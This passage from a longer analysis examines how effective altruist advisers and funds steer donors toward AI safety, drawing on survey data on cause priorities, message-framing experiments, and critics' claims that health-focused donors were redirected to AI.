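Wealthy donors can also ask for a series of meetings about a cause. Coefficient Giving's *Learning journeys* describes a philanthropist who asked about global health in early 2025. Staff arranged eight sessions with their own and outside experts, adjusted the sessions as they learned the donor's priorities, and recommended grants based on the donor's interests. If the choice of cause matters most, an adviser who starts from the donor's interests gives up the best chance to make the money do more good. But a donor who wants to fund health might leave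 if the adviser kept bringing up AI.

Giving What We Can, which advises across causes, tells donors that choosing to work on catastrophic risks involves "judgement calls that depend on your worldview". For donors who choose this cause, it recommends funds over individual charities because the field changes quickly and results are hard to measure. Donors have even less to decide if they give to its own Risks and Resilience Fund, because its research team divides the money. According to Giving What We Can's *April news big risks small bites AI World Malaria Day and more*, the team planned at the time to give half to the Long-Term Future Fund and half to Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund.

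A donor who chooses a fund for catastrophic risks usually lets somebody else decide how much goes to AI. Giving What We Can's *Founders Pledge* page lists some of the grants from Founders Pledge's fund, including one for a workshop on protective equipment for pandemics and another for diplomatic talks about AI between the United States and China. Giving What We Can used to recommend this fund but now lists only funds backed by evaluators it has investigated, so the fund's removal isn't a judgement on its grants.

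Longview advises donors mostly in private, so outsiders see little of its advice. Forethought, a group that studies large strategic questions, reported that Longview and Coefficient Giving had both endorsed it and were recommending it to donors. A donor who consults both advisers may therefore get the same recommendation.

### How the case for AI safety has changed

In 2016, one of the main arguments for funding AI safety was that the field was neglected. Donors don't have to care about future generations to accept this argument, but it weakens as the field receives more money, so fundraisers now argue that particular kinds of AI safety work are neglected.

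EA Funds argues that many large funders mainly consider grants above a certain size, even though the established groups they support needed small grants to get started. EA Funds started its new AI fund with about $1 million and says the field could use several times more. It promises quick decisions and accepts that most grants will achieve little.

Small donors also worry that if they give, a large funder will give less. Suppose an AI safety group needs $1 million and Open Philanthropy plans to provide all of it. If another donor gives $100,000, Open Philanthropy can give $900,000 and spend the remaining $100,000 on another project. The donor has then in effect paid for that other project, which may be less valuable. *A case for donating to AI risk reduction*, by tlevin, argues that individuals can still reduce the risk from AI in several ways, even with small gifts. The author worked on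 Open Philanthropy's AI governance team but wrote in a personal capacity, and several senior colleagues had disagreed. The post is for people already worried about AI, so it doesn't compare AI safety with other causes.

Some donors make the opposite mistake and assume that if Coefficient Giving has paid only part of a group's budget, the rest isn't worth funding. A commenter described this belief under a post about groups that raise money for effective charities. Coefficient Giving replied that it often limits its share to encourage other donors, and that it considers these groups worth funding at their full budgets. It doesn't publish its assessments of individual grantees but will discuss them with interested donors, so a small donor who doesn't ask can't tell which groups have a real funding gap.

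The argument from the size of the stakes can depend most on long-termism, since extinction looks far worse if future people count. Giving What We Can's *You can help reduce the greatest risks to humanity* lists the threats as "Unsafe AI. Engineered pandemics. Nuclear war. Stable totalitarianism." The first three could kill many people alive today. Stable totalitarianism is especially bad because it might last for generations, so the case for preventing it depends more on concern for the future.

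Fundraisers now emphasize harm to people alive today more than they did before. Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* supports projects meant to help "people living today as well as the long-term future of humanity". Coefficient Giving's 2025 explanation of its worldviews also relied less on the distant future than the 2018 plan did.

Shorter timelines strengthen this argument, because an AI catastrophe in the next few years would affect more of the people alive today than one in 2100. They also give donors a reason to hurry. EA Funds adds that much more philanthropic money may arrive soon and that the field has too few organisations ready to use it. It cites the faster health spending by Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures and calls for a similar surge in AI. Neither reason for speed requires long-termism, but both depend on forecasts, about AI and about donors respectively.

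People in the movement seem to have shifted slightly in the same direction. Rethink Priorities surveys them regularly, and Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* found that AI's rating rose between 2022 and 2024, while agreement with long-termism fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. People who agree with long-termism still rate AI more highly than those who don't.

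One reader asked why anyone would call AI a long-termist cause when many people expect the danger within ten years. The reply was that respondents who rated AI highly also gave almost twice as much to long-termist work. This is weak evidence about their motives. The survey's definition of that category included global catastrophic risks, so a respondent worried only about people alive today would have had good reason to choose it.

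### How people respond to the appeals

No published experiment seems to have tested whether an appeal about AI risk makes people donate to AI safety. Researchers have measured easier outcomes, such as whether people like the cause or think the risk is high.

*Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism* describes three experiments by Rethink Priorities. In one, about 1,200 British adults rated several ideas and causes from 1 to 7 after seeing their names and descriptions. AI safety averaged 6.00, reducing global catastrophic risks 5.95, effective giving 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. An estimated 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism. Longtermism also did worst in a test on about 2,100 American adults, whether they saw the name, a description or both. Fundraisers who have stopped emphasising the distant future therefore seem to have judged the public's preferences correctly.

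But liking a cause is different from acting on it. Relatively few of the British respondents wanted to learn more about pandemic preparedness, though they liked it about as much as AI safety. They also rated all the options together, so the scores might have been different if each person had seen only one.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to get people to act, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. This doesn't contradict the British result, because Rethink Priorities described a cause and didn't ask people to respond to a story about extinction. Most AI safety grants don't protect jobs, so donors attracted by a message about unemployment might reasonably feel misled.

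*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* reports an experiment in which the share of readers who gave AI the highest possible risk rating rose from 2% to 9% after they read a fearful article. The fearful article raised perceived risk more than a hopeful or mixed one did, but readers found it less credible, which reduced the effect.

Experiments with donations do exist for global health. In *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, 1,949 Americans divided $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation, before and after reading a message or talking to an AI model. Compared with a control conversation, the message increased donations to the malaria charity by 28.7% and the dialogue by 45.9%. Researchers could run the same test with an AI safety fund, but the effect might be weaker because the experiment relied on persuasive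 evidence and AI safety has much less evidence of results.

### What members and leaders would choose

The Rethink Priorities surveys show how people in the movement would divide its resources. Respondents rate each cause on a five-point scale, from deserving no resources to being the top priority. About 3,000 people rated causes in late 2022 and about 1,850 in 2024. Respondents choose to take part, and a little over half of those in the earlier survey considered themselves highly engaged, so the results probably overrepresent the people who spend the most time on effective altruism.

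In 2015 global health was clearly the top cause among survey respondents. AI has risen steadily since then, and by 2024 about 70% of respondents rated each cause as a top or near-top priority. AI was the top priority for 35% and global health for 30%. Some of the change may come from different people answering, since the surveys don't follow the same group over time.

Ratings don't show how people would divide a budget, so Rethink Priorities asked about this in a supplementary survey between December 2023 and January 2024. About 600 people took part, though not all answered every question. On average, respondents would give 29.7% to global health and development, 23.2% to AI, 18.7% to farm animals, 16.0% to other catastrophic risks, 5.1% to wild animals and 7.3% to other causes (Jamie E and Moss, 2024, *EA Survey*).

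The table compares this split with estimates of actual giving and with answers from 25 people at a 2024 meeting of the movement's leaders. Rethink Priorities published the answers on the EA Forum.

| Cause | Community, winter 2023–24 | Leaders, 2024 | Actual giving, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 29.7% | 15.7% | about 50% |
| AI safety | 23.2% | 26.8% | 19–28% |
| Farm animals | 18.7% | 14.7% | about 10% |
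| Everything else | 28.4% | 42.8% | about 12–21% |

AI safety's share in 2025 was close to what both groups wanted, and its share at Coefficient Giving is higher still. Global health received much more than either group would have given it, and farm animals received less. In 2019, the year of the estimate that Jamie E and Moss used for comparison, AI was getting less than respondents wanted.

Funding differs from the survey results because each respondent counts equally, while a few donors supply most of the money. Many people who give through GiveWell may also have no interest in the movement or its surveys. And respondents described an ideal, so they may not have considered how quickly each field could use the money.

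People disagreed more than the averages show. According to Jamie E and Moss, roughly half of respondents would give global health the largest or joint largest share, and 37% would do the same for AI. The leaders' answers for AI ranged from about 5% to 45%.

The 2024 survey of the whole community used broader categories. In *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize*, Ballan reports averages of 36.6% for helping people in the near term, 35.0% for long-termist causes, 24.3% for animals and 10.0% for everything else. These add up to about 106%, so they are only approximate, but they suggest that the average member would divide the budget among several causes.

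The leaders' answers depend heavily on who attended. Organisers chose the 2024 group with a particular focus on branding and funding decisions. Attendees had only 30 minutes to complete the survey. It also offered options missing from the community's version, such as building effective altruism and related communities, which received 10.2%. Removing that option and scaling up the rest raises AI's share to about 30% and global health's to about 17%.

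An earlier survey was even more clearly biased. In July 2019, 33 of the 56 people who received it answered, and they wanted to give 54.3% to long-term causes and 23.5% to near-term ones. *EA Leaders Forum survey on EA priorities data and analysis* shows that six respondents worked for Open Philanthropy and four for the Future of Humanity Institute. GiveWell was not among the organisations named. After a reader complained that groups working on global poverty were missing, one of the organisers' staff agreed that the event had leaned towards long-termism.

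Between 2019 and 2024, the share that leaders wanted for AI stayed about the same, while the shares for global health and farm animals each rose by more than five percentage points. A change in who was invited could explain this, but the figures don't suggest that leaders have become steadily more focused on AI.

### The complaint about steering donors towards AI

Critics have long said that the movement attracts people who want to help the poor and then directs them to AI. Dylan Matthews made an early version of this complaint in Vox in 2015, writing that effective altruism had been mostly about poverty but was increasingly about funding computer science research. *Effective altruism is a big tent* replied that the movement had "always been about challenging received wisdom".

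Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* made a harsher accusation in 2024. It relied on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, which argues that effective altruists talked about poverty to the public and new recruits while the movement's core focused on ideas from people such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky. On the EA Forum, a critic called Disgruntled EA described "watching money get redirected from the Global South to AI researchers" and thought that much of it would otherwise have gone to global health.

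Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 Cause Prioritization* reports that 42% of respondents had changed causes after joining effective altruism. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty (about 24% of all respondents), and 54% had moved towards the long-term future or catastrophic risks.

Engagement follows the same pattern. In 2024, highly engaged respondents would have given 38.9% to long-termist causes and 29.6% to near-term causes that help people. For less engaged respondents, the shares were 29.7% and 45.8%. This could mean that the movement persuades people to care about AI, or that people who care about health are less likely to become deeply involved. The surveys can't fully separate these explanations, and they miss many of the people who left because they were unhappy.

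Effective altruists openly encourage one another to reconsider which cause does the most good, so changing causes doesn't show that anybody was deceived. Most respondents to the supplementary survey said the movement's general ideas had mattered more to them than its causes. But nearly a third thought they would probably not have joined if the movement had done little for the cause they cared about most at the time. A clear explanation at the start would have mattered a lot to these people.

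Some evidence suggests that leaders thought about how much to show newcomers. According to a staff member who attended the 2019 meeting, participants worried more about publicising strange ideas than about people working on them. They didn't want newcomers to see effective altruists as people doing speculative research with no obvious public benefit. This fits Gleiberman's distinction between public and internal discussion, though the staff member's example was research on psychedelics, not AI.

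A grant to Giving What We Can also supports the critics' view. Open Philanthropy's *Giving What We Can General Support* lists the $600,000 grant under the funder's work to build the community focused on catastrophic risks. This might surprise someone who took the Giving What We Can pledge in order to fund bed nets. The label suggests that Open Philanthropy valued the organisation partly as a way to find people for that work, though it may only show how the funder filed the grant.

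The claim that AI was a hidden goal from the beginning is harder to believe. In 2012 GiveWell publicly refused to recommend the best-known charity working on AI risk, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy explained its change of mind publicly and at length. Poverty was also members' top cause by a wide margin in 2015, so it was more than a recruiting message.

The flow of money also counts against the idea that health was mainly bait. Coefficient Giving funds groups that raise money for global health. Those groups moved about $300 million in 2025, and Coefficient Giving hopes they will reach more than $500 million a year within three to five years. Funding them would be a strange choice if the aim were to turn health donors into AI donors. The critics have a stronger case about careers, because the people who change causes are often choosing where to work as well as where to give.

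The leaders at the 2024 meeting favoured changes that would make this kind of steering less common. They strongly agreed that most outreach about AI should avoid presenting effective altruist ideas, and that top universities should have separate student groups for AI safety and effective altruism. They leaned slightly against promoting AI safety more than other effective altruist ideas. Someone interested in malaria could then join an effective altruist group without being recruited to work on AI, while someone worried about AI could go straight to an AI safety group.
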